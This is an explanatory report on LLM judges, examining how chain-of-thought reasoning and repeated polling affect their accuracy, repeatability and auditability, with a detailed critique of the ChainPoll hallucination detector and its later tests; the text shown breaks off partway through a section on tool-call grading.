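# Chain-of-Thought and Repeated Polling in LLM Judges: Effects on Accuracy and Auditability

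## What an LLM judge does and what the two additions change

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that follows written instructions to grade or compare pieces of text, usually the outputs of other models. Researchers use such judges to rank chatbots on public leaderboards, and developers use the verdicts as feedback when they train new models. LLM judges are appealing largely because human graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures are also cheap, but they mostly count the words that an output shares with a reference text, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field. Counting shared words works badly for open-ended questions with many good answers.

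LLM judging took its present form in 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, called MT-Bench, had six chatbots answer them, and compared the verdicts of LLM judges with about 3,000 votes by human experts.

The two additions came from work on problem solving. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before its answer. Later that year Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had a model work through the same problem several times and took the most common final answer, a procedure they called self-consistency. Papers on LLM judges mostly use that word to mean how closely a judge's repeated verdicts on one item match, so polling is a clearer name for asking for the verdict k times and combining the answers.

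Neither chain-of-thought nor repeated polling automatically carries over to judging. Wrong solutions to an arithmetic problem tend to scatter over many numbers, so the most common answer can be right even when most attempts fail. A judge that can only answer yes or no has just one possible wrong verdict, so if most of its attempts fail, the most common verdict is wrong.

### One item, judged three ways

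Suppose a judge has to check an answer against a source passage. An invented prompt for the task might run:

> Passage: The Harrow Street library closed in March 2019 for repairs to its roof. It reopened in June 2021 with a new reading room on the second floor.
>
> Question: What changed when the library reopened?
>
> Answer to check: It reopened in June 2021 with a new reading room on the second floor, which doubled its seating.
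>
> Does the passage support every claim in the answer? Reply with one word, YES or NO.

The date and the reading room are in the passage. The doubled seating is not, so the correct verdict is NO.

With this prompt, the judge returns a direct verdict, "NO", without writing any reasoning first. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had their judges grade trivia answers this way, allowing only "correct" or "incorrect".

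Changing the last line of the prompt to "Check each claim against the passage, then reply YES or NO" adds reasoning. The judge might now write, "The passage gives June 2021 as the reopening date and mentions the second-floor reading room. It contains nothing about seating. NO." The text that supports the verdict is called the rationale. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, so a rationale can change the verdict only if it comes first.

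Polling means sending the judge the same prompt several times. Five calls might return NO, YES, NO, NO, YES, which gives NO by majority vote or a score of 0.6 for NO by averaging. Polling can be combined with reasoning, so that each call returns its own rationale and verdict. ChainPoll, a 2023 method for detecting unsupported claims, uses this combination.

Papers differ in what they count as "reasoning" and "no reasoning." The default MT-Bench prompt already asks for a short explanation before the verdict. Zheng and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt goes further and tells the judge to solve the question itself before looking at the two answers, so their comparison of the two prompts includes no direct verdict. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, includes a "vanilla" judge that names the better response and need not explain why. It compares this judge with one from the Arena-Hard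 leaderboard that reasons first but also chooses among five options, including a tie, instead of two. Any difference in their results could come from the reasoning or from the change in options.

### Scoring one response or comparing two

The library prompt is an example of pointwise judging, in which the judge sees one response and gives it a score or a label. The prompt often includes a rubric, a set of written criteria defining each score. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. For the library item, the second response might leave out the clause about seating. Li and colleagues add a listwise form, in which the judge sees three or more responses at once.

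Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between comparing responses in pairs and scoring them one at a time. The number of pairs grows quickly, and ten chatbots make 45 pairs for each question. Scoring avoids this, but it may miss subtle differences between two responses, and scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes.

Judges that compare two responses are prone to position bias, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first (or second) in the prompt. The usual precaution is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and to count a win only if the same response wins both times. This takes two calls per item, but it is not polling as defined above, because the prompt changes between calls.

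### From probabilities to a verdict

A judge does not produce "YES" or "NO" directly. At the point where the verdict belongs, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reads the verdict from those probabilities:

$$P(\text{YES}) = \frac{q(\text{YES})}{q(\text{YES}) + q(\text{NO})}$$

Here q(YES) is the total probability of all the tokens that express a yes, and q(NO) is the same total for no. The result is the judgement distribution, the probability the judge gives each possible verdict. If P(NO) is 0.6 for the library item, a single printed "NO" shows that no was the more likely verdict but not by how much.

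The loss can matter more with scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, distinguish the mode, the single most probable score, from the mean, which weights every possible score by its probability. Suppose two responses each get an 8 with probability 0.6, but with probability 0.4 the first gets a 7 and the second gets a 9. The mode is 8 for both, so they tie, while their means are 7.6 and 8.4.

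How the software picks a token from the distribution depends on a setting called temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the standard formula, in which z is a token's raw score and T the temperature:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

With two possible verdicts, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. The library item has odds of 1.5 to 1 for NO at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the odds become 2.25 to 1 and the probability of NO rises to 0.69; at 2, it falls to 0.55. As T approaches zero, the probability of the leading token approaches 1. Software therefore treats "temperature 0" as greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Temperature never changes which verdict is more probable. A judge at temperature 0 returns NO for both a 60–40 item and a 99–1 item, so the printed verdict doesn't show how close the probabilities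 were.

For direct verdicts, then, polling at temperature 1 is a rough way to estimate numbers that the model has already computed. It is still useful where a provider does not reveal token probabilities. Reasoning complicates the picture. Once the judge has written a rationale r, the probabilities at the verdict depend on that particular r, and the full distribution is an average over all the rationales that the judge might have written:

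$$P(\text{verdict}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{verdict} \mid r)$$

Polling with a new rationale each time samples from this whole sum, while reading the token probabilities after one rationale gives only one term of it.

### Why identical prompts can return different verdicts

Above temperature 0, a judge's verdicts can vary between runs because the software draws tokens at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models 29 pairwise questions, 50 times each, at temperature 1. On average, about 14 per cent of a judge's verdicts on a question went against its majority verdict. In the library example, this flip rate is two in five, or 40 per cent. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between trials, so position bias may account for some of the flips. The responses were also closely matched, and pairs with an obvious winner would probably show fewer flips.

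Setting the temperature to 0, as *JudgeBench* did "to ensure reproducibility", does not fully remove variation between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers round each sum to a fixed number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is and can change the order of the additions. A user who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get slightly different probabilities.

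Small numerical variations usually don't change the output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), which lists LLM judges among the workflows that treat greedy decoding as repeatable, explains that a tiny change can alter the output when the two leading tokens are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation and found it negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. In a direct verdict, a near-tie matters only at the verdict token, whereas a judge that reasons first may write a hundred tokens before its verdict, and a change to any of them alters the text that all later tokens depend on.

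The size of the effect varies widely between models. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, gave four judges the same items ten times at temperature 0 and found flip rates from 0.13 to 9.7 per cent. All four ran on one cloud platform, and Ayyagari did not isolate the causes. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 5 per cent of verdicts on Arena-Hard flipped, yet the sets of top-ranked chatbots were the same in all ten runs. Someone who reads only the ranking may therefore miss instability that matters to anyone who needs the verdict on a particular answer.

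### Measuring agreement with people

Studies of LLM judges report human agreement, or how closely a judge's verdicts match those of human graders, using several statistics that are not interchangeable. The simplest is accuracy, also called raw agreement, which is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. Including or excluding ties can change accuracy substantially. In the first-turn MT-Bench results of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85 per cent of pairwise votes with ties excluded and 66 per cent with ties included.

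Accuracy also flatters a judge when one label is common. If people mark 90 of 100 answers as supported, a judge that returns YES every time is 90 per cent accurate and detects nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items to which both raters give the same label, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by luck alone, given how often each of them uses each label. The judge that always returns YES has $p_o = p_e = 0.9$ and a kappa of 0. If the judge and the human each mark 80 of 100 answers YES and agree on 84, chance agreement is 0.68 and kappa is 0.5. Thakur and colleagues prefer a similar statistic, Scott's pi, because of known theoretical problems with kappa. One of their judges agreed with humans on more than 80 per cent of answers but had a pi of only 0.59.

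Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and report that 85 per cent agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Correction for chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. It would require chance agreement of 71 per cent, whereas three equally common verdicts (first better, second better, tie) would give 33 per cent. Ties probably explain much of the rest, because Norman and colleagues leave out items that people marked as ties when they compute raw agreement.

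Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two raters and to numerical scales, where it can treat 7 versus 8 as a smaller disagreement than 2 versus 8. It equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so if raters disagree a quarter as much as chance would predict, alpha is 0.75. Researchers also use alpha to compare a judge with itself across runs. In that case, a high value is evidence that the judge's scores are repeatable, but not that they agree with human scores.

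Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If people give three answers 2, 3 and 5 and the judge gives them 6, 7 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the judge scores each answer four points too high. Spearman's version compares only the rank order. Thakur and colleagues tested a crude check of whether the response contains the reference answer word for word. It ranked nine models almost exactly as people did (a correlation of 0.99), but its pi on individual answers was only 0.64.

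AUROC applies when the judge gives a graded score and the human label is yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two answers with unsupported claims get suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound answers get 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairings are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. A score with many possible values has an advantage on AUROC over a bare yes or no, which produces many ties.

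### Accurate, repeatable, auditable

People who recommend reasoning or polling may be claiming that it makes verdicts more accurate, more repeatable, or easier to audit. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

A judge can be repeatable without being accurate. If the seating claim fools a judge into giving YES, the wrong verdict, with a probability of 0.8, two single verdicts will match 68 per cent of the time. A majority vote over five independent polls gives YES 94 per cent of the time, and two such votes match 89 per cent of the time. Polling has made the verdict much more repeatable, but also more often wrong. Norman and colleagues found something similar in two real judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose agreement with themselves across runs exceeded 0.95 even though both had a marked position bias.

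Switching judges can also improve accuracy while making verdicts less repeatable. One judge might return exactly the same verdicts every time and be right on 60 of 100 items. Another that gives the right verdict with probability 0.75 on every item will be right on about 75, but two of its runs will agree on only about 62 or 63.

Auditability is the extent to which an outsider can repeat a verdict, trace it to evidence, and find out when and why it is wrong. Zheng and colleagues listed explainability as one of two key benefits of LLM judges, because judges give explanations along with scores. Suppose the judge in the library example writes, "The passage states that the new reading room doubled the seating. YES." The verdict is wrong and may well differ on the next run, but anyone with the passage can find the mistake in seconds. A judge that returned only "NO" on every run would be accurate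 and repeatable, but the reviewer would have to work out which of the claims failed.

A rationale can also mislead. If the judge writes "The passage puts the reopening in July 2021, so the date is wrong. NO", the verdict counts as correct in every accuracy statistic, even though the stated reason is false. Even a reason that matches the passage may not be faithful, meaning that it may not state what determined the verdict. With polling, a three-to-two split marks the library item as worth a second look but doesn't show the reviewer which part of the answer to check.

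## ChainPoll and what its test showed

*ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023) combines reasoning and polling to catch hallucinations, which are claims that are false or that the source text does not support. Both authors worked at Galileo, which sells tools for checking the output of language models. ChainPoll beat every rival in the paper's main test by a wide margin. This result is weaker evidence for reasoning and polling than the margin suggests, because the test could not separate their effects and a change in the prompt's wording moved the average score as much as switching to the best rival did.

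### How ChainPoll scores an answer

The judge in ChainPoll is gpt-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023. Its prompt asks whether an answer contains hallucinations and tells it to reason before it replies yes or no. The software sends the same prompt k times, usually five, and the score is the share of yes verdicts:

$$S = \frac{\text{number of yes verdicts}}{k}$$

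Suppose the answer about the Harrow Street library goes through ChainPoll. Three of the five rationales state that the passage contains nothing about seating and end in yes, while the other two do not address the claim and end in no. The score is 3/5, or 0.6. A majority vote would return yes, just as it would if all five verdicts were yes. Galileo's product documentation gives a similar example with three polls, two of which return yes, for a score of 0.667. In that example, yes means the documents do support the answer, so a low score is the warning sign.

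Galileo justifies polling with the argument from mathematics problems that wrong answers scatter, which doesn't carry over to yes-or-no verdicts.

For its reasoning, ChainPoll uses what Friel and Sanyal call "detailed CoT", a prompt engineered to draw out a specific and systematic explanation. They did not publish the prompt, but they printed one rationale it produced. An answer about medical research had said that a study covered severe influenza cases over five seasons. The judge restated that claim, checked the four retrieved documents, found no support in any of them, and concluded that the answer was unsupported. Galileo shows these rationales to its customers as explanations of the score.

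### How G-Eval differs

Friel and Sanyal considered G-Eval the closest earlier method. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had a model rate texts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence or consistency with a source article. The prompt describes the task and the criteria, then lists evaluation steps such as reading the article, comparing the summary with it and assigning a score. The model writes these steps itself, once for each criterion, and Liu and colleagues call them a chain of thought. The same steps are reused in the prompt for every text, which ends with a form for "scores ONLY". The judge writes nothing about the particular text before rating it, so G-Eval's ratings are direct verdicts despite the chain-of-thought label. With GPT-4 as the judge, removing the steps only slightly lowered the average Spearman correlation with human ratings of summaries, from 0.514 to 0.500.

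G-Eval's final score is the mean of the possible ratings, each weighted by the probability the model assigns it. Liu and colleagues introduced the weighting because models tend to give whole numbers and often favour one of them, which leaves many texts tied. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so they asked it for each rating 20 times and used the frequency of each answer as its probability, which makes G-Eval with GPT-4 a polling method too.

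Friel and Sanyal credit ChainPoll's advantage over G-Eval to its prompt, its use of yes-or-no verdicts instead of numerical scores, and the choice of gpt-3.5-turbo. The model cannot explain the gap in their own test, because they ran G-Eval on gpt-3.5-turbo too. More polling cannot explain it either, since they list G-Eval at 20 calls per answer and ChainPoll at five. The remaining possible explanations are reasoning about the particular item, the wording of the prompt and the yes-or-no format, but all three changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects. Friel and Sanyal say that yes-or-no verdicts worked better than scores in early experiments, even with a single call, but they give no figures.

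### RealHall and its labels

Friel and Sanyal built their own benchmark, RealHall, because they thought the existing ones were too easy or too artificial. One benchmark they rejected, HaluEval, contained hallucinations that ChatGPT had written on request. In its question-answering part, the hallucinated answers averaged 66 characters and the others 14, so a detector could do well just by measuring length.

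RealHall has four datasets, two with source documents and two without:

- **COVID-QA** has questions about Covid-19, each with four passages retrieved from a large collection.
- **DROP** has questions that require some counting or arithmetic over facts in a passage.
- **Open Assistant** has opening requests that people wrote for a ChatGPT-like assistant.
- **TriviaQA** has trivia questions, which the model answers from memory.

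In most of the experiments gpt-3.5-turbo also wrote the answers, so ChainPoll's judge was usually grading its own model's work.

People labelled the Open Assistant answers in the earliest experiments. Friel and Sanyal then wrote a prompt for GPT-4 to do the same job and found that it disagreed with the annotators no more often than they disagreed with one another, so they made GPT-4 the only annotator for COVID-QA and TriviaQA. For DROP, they used a standard score that counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer, and they labelled an answer as hallucinated only if it shared no words. This rule is crude, because an answer of "John Brown" passes when the reference is "John Smith". Friel and Sanyal set the cut-off at zero because it agreed with GPT-4 better than the alternatives did, so GPT-4 influenced the DROP labels as well.

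A high score on RealHall therefore shows mostly that a method reproduces GPT-4's verdicts. That was useful to Galileo, which considered GPT-4 a very good judge but too expensive for routine use. The score is weaker evidence that the method agrees with human judges. The same two authors wrote both the labelling prompt and the ChainPoll prompt. If both prompts reflect the same idea of what counts as a hallucination, ChainPoll would have an advantage over methods that other people designed.

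### Where the lead came from

ChainPoll had an average AUROC of 0.781 across the four datasets. The next-best method, SelfCheck-BertScore, had 0.673. G-Eval had 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

SelfCheck-BertScore, the best rival in the test, is one version of SelfCheckGPT, a method that also relies on repetition but polls the model that wrote the answer instead of a judge. The model answers the same question again, 20 times in Friel and Sanyal's account, and the method checks whether the new answers agree with the original. If the original gives 2021 as the year a library reopened and most of the new answers give other years, the date is suspect. The BertScore version measures agreement with a neural text-similarity score, and an n-gram version uses word frequencies. Friel and Sanyal tested both of these but not the version that prompts a language model to do the comparison,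 which *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) described as "convincingly the best" but computationally heavy.

Friel and Sanyal also ran ChainPoll with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, keeping the polling the same. The table gives the AUROC of both versions and of SelfCheck-BertScore.

| Dataset | ChainPoll, detailed CoT | ChainPoll, ordinary CoT | SelfCheck-BertScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 0.697 | 0.629 | 0.555 |
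| TriviaQA | 0.847 | 0.818 | 0.784 |
| COVID-QA | 0.785 | 0.707 | 0.686 |
| DROP | 0.794 | 0.537 | 0.665 |
| Average | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.673 |

With an ordinary prompt, chain-of-thought reasoning and repeated polling together only tie with the best alternative method. ChainPoll's average lead comes entirely from its more elaborate prompt.

DROP accounts for more than half of the difference between the two prompts. Ordinary chain-of-thought did barely better than guessing on DROP, perhaps because checking an answer to an arithmetic question means redoing the arithmetic. On the other three datasets, SelfCheck-BertScore averaged 0.675, the ordinary prompt 0.718, and the detailed prompt 0.776. So even without DROP, more than half of ChainPoll's lead over SelfCheck-BertScore came from the wording of the prompt.

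Some of these gaps may be noise. Friel and Sanyal did not report error bars or the number of items in each dataset. If a dataset had 200 answers, 50 of them hallucinated, an AUROC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the 0.029 gap between the two prompts on TriviaQA. Testing both prompts on the same answers makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The 0.257 gap on DROP is much harder to attribute to chance.

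### The comparisons nobody ran

Measuring the separate effects of chain-of-thought and polling would require at least four versions of the judge: a direct verdict polled once, a direct verdict polled five times, a chain-of-thought verdict polled once, and a chain-of-thought verdict polled five times. Friel and Sanyal tested only the last of these, with two different prompts.

The missing single-poll version matters because polling could explain a lot of the AUROC or none of it. A hypothetical judge that flags 70 per cent of hallucinated answers and 40 per cent of sound ones has an AUROC of 0.65 when asked once. If its errors are pure chance, so that each call has a 70 per cent probability of flagging any hallucinated answer and a 40 per cent probability of flagging any sound one, averaging five independent polls raises the AUROC to 0.83. But if the judge flags the same answers every time,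 the AUROC stays at 0.65. Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes, and without a single-poll result there is no way to tell where gpt-3.5-turbo fell on RealHall.

The test also measured only agreement with the labels. Friel and Sanyal did not check how much a ChainPoll score changes when someone runs all five polls again, or how often the rationales were correct.

### The result on SummEval

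ChainPoll did less well on SummEval, an older benchmark of human-rated news summaries. Friel and Sanyal left SummEval out of RealHall but reported the results in an appendix. ChainPoll's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.427 with human ratings of consistency, meaning how well the summary sticks to the article. The correlation for perplexity was higher, at 0.458. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and requires no judging, reasoning or polling.

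Friel and Sanyal argue that SummEval tests for the wrong thing, because a method can do well on it by spotting weak systems. Its summaries come from 24 systems, all weaker than the language models of 2023 and some barely coherent. One system produced the line "the foxes host the foxes at west brom in sunday". Modern models assign such text a very low probability, so perplexity identifies the bad systems without comparing any summary with its article. When Friel and Sanyal plotted each system's perplexity against its share of faulty summaries, a few of the worst systems accounted for many of the faults. On RealHall, where a recent model had written the answers, methods based on token probabilities performed close to chance.

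The explanation is convincing for perplexity, and GPT-4's verdicts support the wider complaint that the benchmark is dated. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 20 per cent of the SummEval summaries but in only 3 per cent of ChatGPT's summaries of the same articles. The human ratings may also be too lenient. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), adjudicators reviewed SummEval items where the original label conflicted with a language model's verdict, and chose the hallucination label in 73 per cent of cases. Still, none of this shows that ChainPoll agrees well with people.

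ChainPoll did come first on SummEval by another statistic, Kendall's tau, with 0.383 against 0.364 for perplexity. Kendall's tau is based on how many pairs of items two sets of scores put in the same order. Liu and colleagues warn that many tied scores can inflate it. When they replaced G-Eval's weighted scores with whole numbers, tau for consistency rose from 0.425 to 0.459, although the Spearman correlation fell slightly. Five yes-or-no polls can produce only six scores, so ties may also explain ChainPoll's lead on tau.

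SummEval also provides a check on how fairly Friel and Sanyal tested G-Eval. In their rerun, G-Eval's Spearman correlation for consistency was 0.309. Liu and colleagues had reported 0.386 with an older GPT-3.5 model and 0.507 with GPT-4, and the GPT-4 result is higher than any in Friel and Sanyal's comparison. Friel and Sanyal expected gpt-3.5-turbo to improve G-Eval, but it did worse on SummEval than the older model. They left out the GPT-4 version because of its cost, which is reasonable for a product, but it means that ChainPoll's large lead is over a weak form of G-Eval.

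### How ChainPoll fared in later tests

Galileo has a commercial interest in these results. It describes ChainPoll as "unique to Galileo" in its documentation and has used the method to score language models in a public ranking, the Galileo Hallucination Index. Independent tests against human labels are therefore stronger evidence than further results on RealHall.

Galileo itself ran the first test of ChainPoll on a large human-labelled collection. *Luna* (Belyi, Friel and colleagues, 2024) used ChainPoll as a baseline for a new, small detector. One of its benchmarks was RAGTruth, a corpus of about 18,000 model-written answers in which experts marked the hallucinations. *Luna* compared ChainPoll with results published in *RAGTruth* (2024), including those for a single prompt to gpt-3.5-turbo, which ChainPoll also used.

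The comparison uses F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that really contain a hallucination) with recall (the share of hallucinated answers that the judge flags). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

ChainPoll's F1 was 0.467, lower than the single prompt's 0.529 and the 0.588 of SelfCheckGPT on the same model. On RealHall, ChainPoll had done better than SelfCheckGPT.

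The results varied by task. ChainPoll had a higher F1 than the single prompt on question answering (0.405 against 0.308) and news summaries (0.469 against 0.371). It did much worse on descriptions written from structured data (0.496 against 0.774), because it caught only 35 per cent of the hallucinated ones. Across all the tasks, the single prompt flagged too many answers, about five for every two that contained a hallucination, while ChainPoll flagged too few, about three for every four. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false alarms might prefer ChainPoll despite its lower overall F1.

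Belyi and colleagues ran a second test on questions about business, legal and medical documents, with labels from GPT-4-turbo. ChainPoll had an AUROC of 0.74 and the single prompt 0.66, reversing the overall result on the human-labelled data. The type of task probably explains more of this reversal than the source of the labels does, because ChainPoll also beat the single prompt on RAGTruth's question-answering items, which have human labels and are the closest match to the second test. ChainPoll also has an advantage on AUROC because it gives a graded score rather than a bare yes or no.

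*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) independently tested ChainPoll on two datasets, RAGTruth and Dolly, a collection of summarization, question-answering and information-extraction tasks. GPT-4o-mini, a newer low-cost OpenAI model, judged answers by three Llama models, and its judgments were compared with human labels. On RAGTruth, ChainPoll's AUROC was 0.674, 0.741 and 0.669 for the three models. RAGAS, which splits an answer into separate statements and checks each one against the source, scored higher for all three, at 0.729, 0.754 and 0.678.

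Galileo argues in its documentation that splitting an answer into separate statements is a weakness. In its example, an answer listed real risk factors for infection but attributed them to the wrong study. RAGAS approved each statement separately and gave the answer a perfect score, while ChainPoll caught the mistake. RAGAS can fail this way, but Sun and colleagues' results suggest that such failures did not determine the ranking on RAGTruth. The order is different when measured by F1, with ChainPoll ahead of RAGAS on the answers of both Llama-2 models.

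Xiong, He and colleagues (*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) list AUROC figures for ChainPoll that match Sun and colleagues' to four decimal places, so they probably reused the earlier results. They add balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on hallucinated answers and on sound ones. The next table compares ChainPoll with a single prompt wherever these later papers give figures for both on human labels.

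| Source and dataset | Writer of the answers | Measure | Single prompt | ChainPoll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belyi and colleagues, RAGTruth | Several models | F1 | 0.529 | 0.467 |
| Sun and colleagues, RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | F1 | 0.672 | 0.707 |
| Sun and colleagues, RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B | F1 | 0.690 | 0.734 |
| Sun and colleagues, Dolly | Llama-2-7B | F1 | 0.548 | 0.558 |
| Sun and colleagues, Dolly | Llama-2-13B | F1 | 0.582 | 0.600 |
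| Sun and colleagues, Dolly | Llama-3-8B | F1 | 0.500 | 0.452 |
| Xiong and colleagues, RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | Balanced accuracy | 0.670 | 0.684 |
| Xiong and colleagues, RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B | Balanced accuracy | 0.730 | 0.738 |
| Xiong and colleagues, Dolly | Llama-2-7B | Balanced accuracy | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Xiong and colleagues, Dolly | Llama-2-13B | Balanced accuracy | 0.670 | 0.680 |

Most of the gains are small. In the independent tests, five calls with reasoning added at most 1.4 percentage points of balanced accuracy over one call, while F1 changed by anywhere from about −5 to +4 points. The single-call prompt was also worded differently, so these differences are not due only to reasoning and polling. Because Friel and Sanyal did not publish their detailed prompt, outside testers may have used something closer to the ordinary version, which had no average lead on RealHall either.

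All these figures are for judges from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o-mini was the newest model tested with ChainPoll, and today's strongest judges may gain more or less from chain-of-thought or repeated polling.

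## Reasoning before the verdict

ChainPoll's test had no version of the judge that skipped the reasoning. Later studies that switched reasoning on and off in the same model show clear gains from reasoning when the judge has to check a calculation or code. Reasoning adds little when the right verdict is obvious or the judge already has the correct answer to compare with, and on some items it makes the verdict worse. Some findings of no effect are hard to interpret because the judge may have kept reasoning after the researchers told it to stop.

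### How written reasoning changes a verdict

*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a yes-or-no geometry question that works as a small judging task. The question is whether 50 is the correct area for a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5.

To give a direct verdict, the model has to work out the area without writing anything down, and it can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. If it reasons first, it can write w² + (2w)² = 125, then w = 5, then 10 × 5 = 50. Each line is a small step that builds on the lines before it. The correct area is then already in the text when the judge gives its verdict, so it only has to compare 50 with 50.

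The same dependence on earlier text can also produce a wrong verdict. Suppose the judge fails to square the 2 and writes w² + 2w² = 125. Then w² is about 41.7, the area is about 83.3, and the judge rejects a correct answer, even though every line after the first follows correctly from the one before. A model may start again and correct such an error, but it may also carry it through to the verdict.

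Reasoning can also mislead a judge even when none of its steps is false. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed individual cases and found that reasoning sometimes led judges to consider irrelevant factors. For example, a judge that only has to check the library answer against its passage might start to weigh how well the answer is written.

The effect on accuracy is therefore the share of verdicts that reasoning corrects minus the share that it spoils:

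$$\Delta\text{Accuracy} = P(\text{direct wrong, reasoned right}) - P(\text{direct right, reasoned wrong})$$

Suppose a judge gets 60 of 100 hard items right with direct verdicts. If reasoning corrects 25 of the 40 errors and spoils 5 of the correct verdicts, the judge gets 80 right. On an easier set of 100 where direct verdicts get 95 right, reasoning can correct at most 5 errors, and spoiling 5 correct verdicts would cancel that gain.

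### Why an explanation after the verdict comes too late

An explanation written after the verdict comes too late to improve it, but can contradict it. In one experiment, Lei and colleagues made the model answer first by starting its reply with "The answer is". In some replies, the model then reasoned and gave a second, different answer. Lei and colleagues scored the first answer, but software that reads the last verdict in a reply would record the second.

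A request for an explanation can affect the verdict even if the explanation comes afterward, because the request is in the prompt. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023), Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee found that ChatGPT's ratings agreed better with human ratings when the prompt asked for an explanation, even if the explanation came after the rating. Perhaps the request leads the model to pick a rating that is easier to defend. Whatever the cause, a gain from adding "explain your verdict" to a prompt doesn't prove that the explanation itself improved the verdict.

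### Prompts, thinking modes and effort settings

Studies use "reasoning" to mean at least three things. In prompted chain-of-thought, an ordinary model is told to reason and does so in its visible reply.

Developers also train models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to reason at length before they answer, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. These models usually reason in a separate block of text that the user may never see, and some have a "thinking mode" that the user can switch off. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this training rewards solving problems and does not directly train judging, so a judge benefits only if the skill carries over to judging.

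Many of these models also have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, that controls how much they reason. A comparison of low and high effort does not test verdicts given without reasoning, because the model reasons at both settings.

Switching thinking off within one model isolates the effect of reasoning at the time of judging, whereas a comparison of two separately trained models also reflects differences in their training. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, includes both kinds of comparison. Its InternVL3.5 judge can run with thinking on or off, while its Qwen3-VL judges are two separate models, one of them trained specifically to think.

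### Early results from prompting

The first strong evidence for reasoning came from mathematics. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to 10 mathematics questions, it failed in 14 of 20 cases with their default prompt. When the prompt told it to solve the problem itself first, it failed in 6. Both prompts asked for some reasoning, so the improvement came from solving the problem first. Even then, GPT-4 often repeated a mistake from the answers it was judging. Zheng and colleagues therefore had it solve each problem in a separate call, before it saw those answers, and then added its solution to the judging prompt. That reduced the failures to 3, although the difference between 3 and 6 is too small to mean much in 20 cases.

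Results for ratings of text quality were less clear. Chiang and Lee found that G-Eval's evaluation steps did not always bring its ratings closer to human ones. But those steps are the same for every text, so the finding is only weak evidence about the effect of reasoning on each text individually. The wording of the reasoning prompt can also greatly affect results, as ChainPoll's results on DROP showed.

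### A null result on tool calls

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking finding of no effect. Its judges grade tool calls, the list of software functions that an AI agent plans to run to answer a user's request. The judge scores each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria: whether it chooses the right tools, names the right inputs, puts the calls in the right order and covers the whole request.

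The scores are compared with those of a program, not with human grades. The program gives its own four scores by checking the plan against a reference plan. If p is the program's score and ℓ the judge's, their agreement on that score is

$$\mu = 1 - |p - \ell|$$

and the agreement on a plan is the average of the four. If the judge gives four 1s and the program gives 1, 1, 0.33 and 1, agreement is about 83 per cent.

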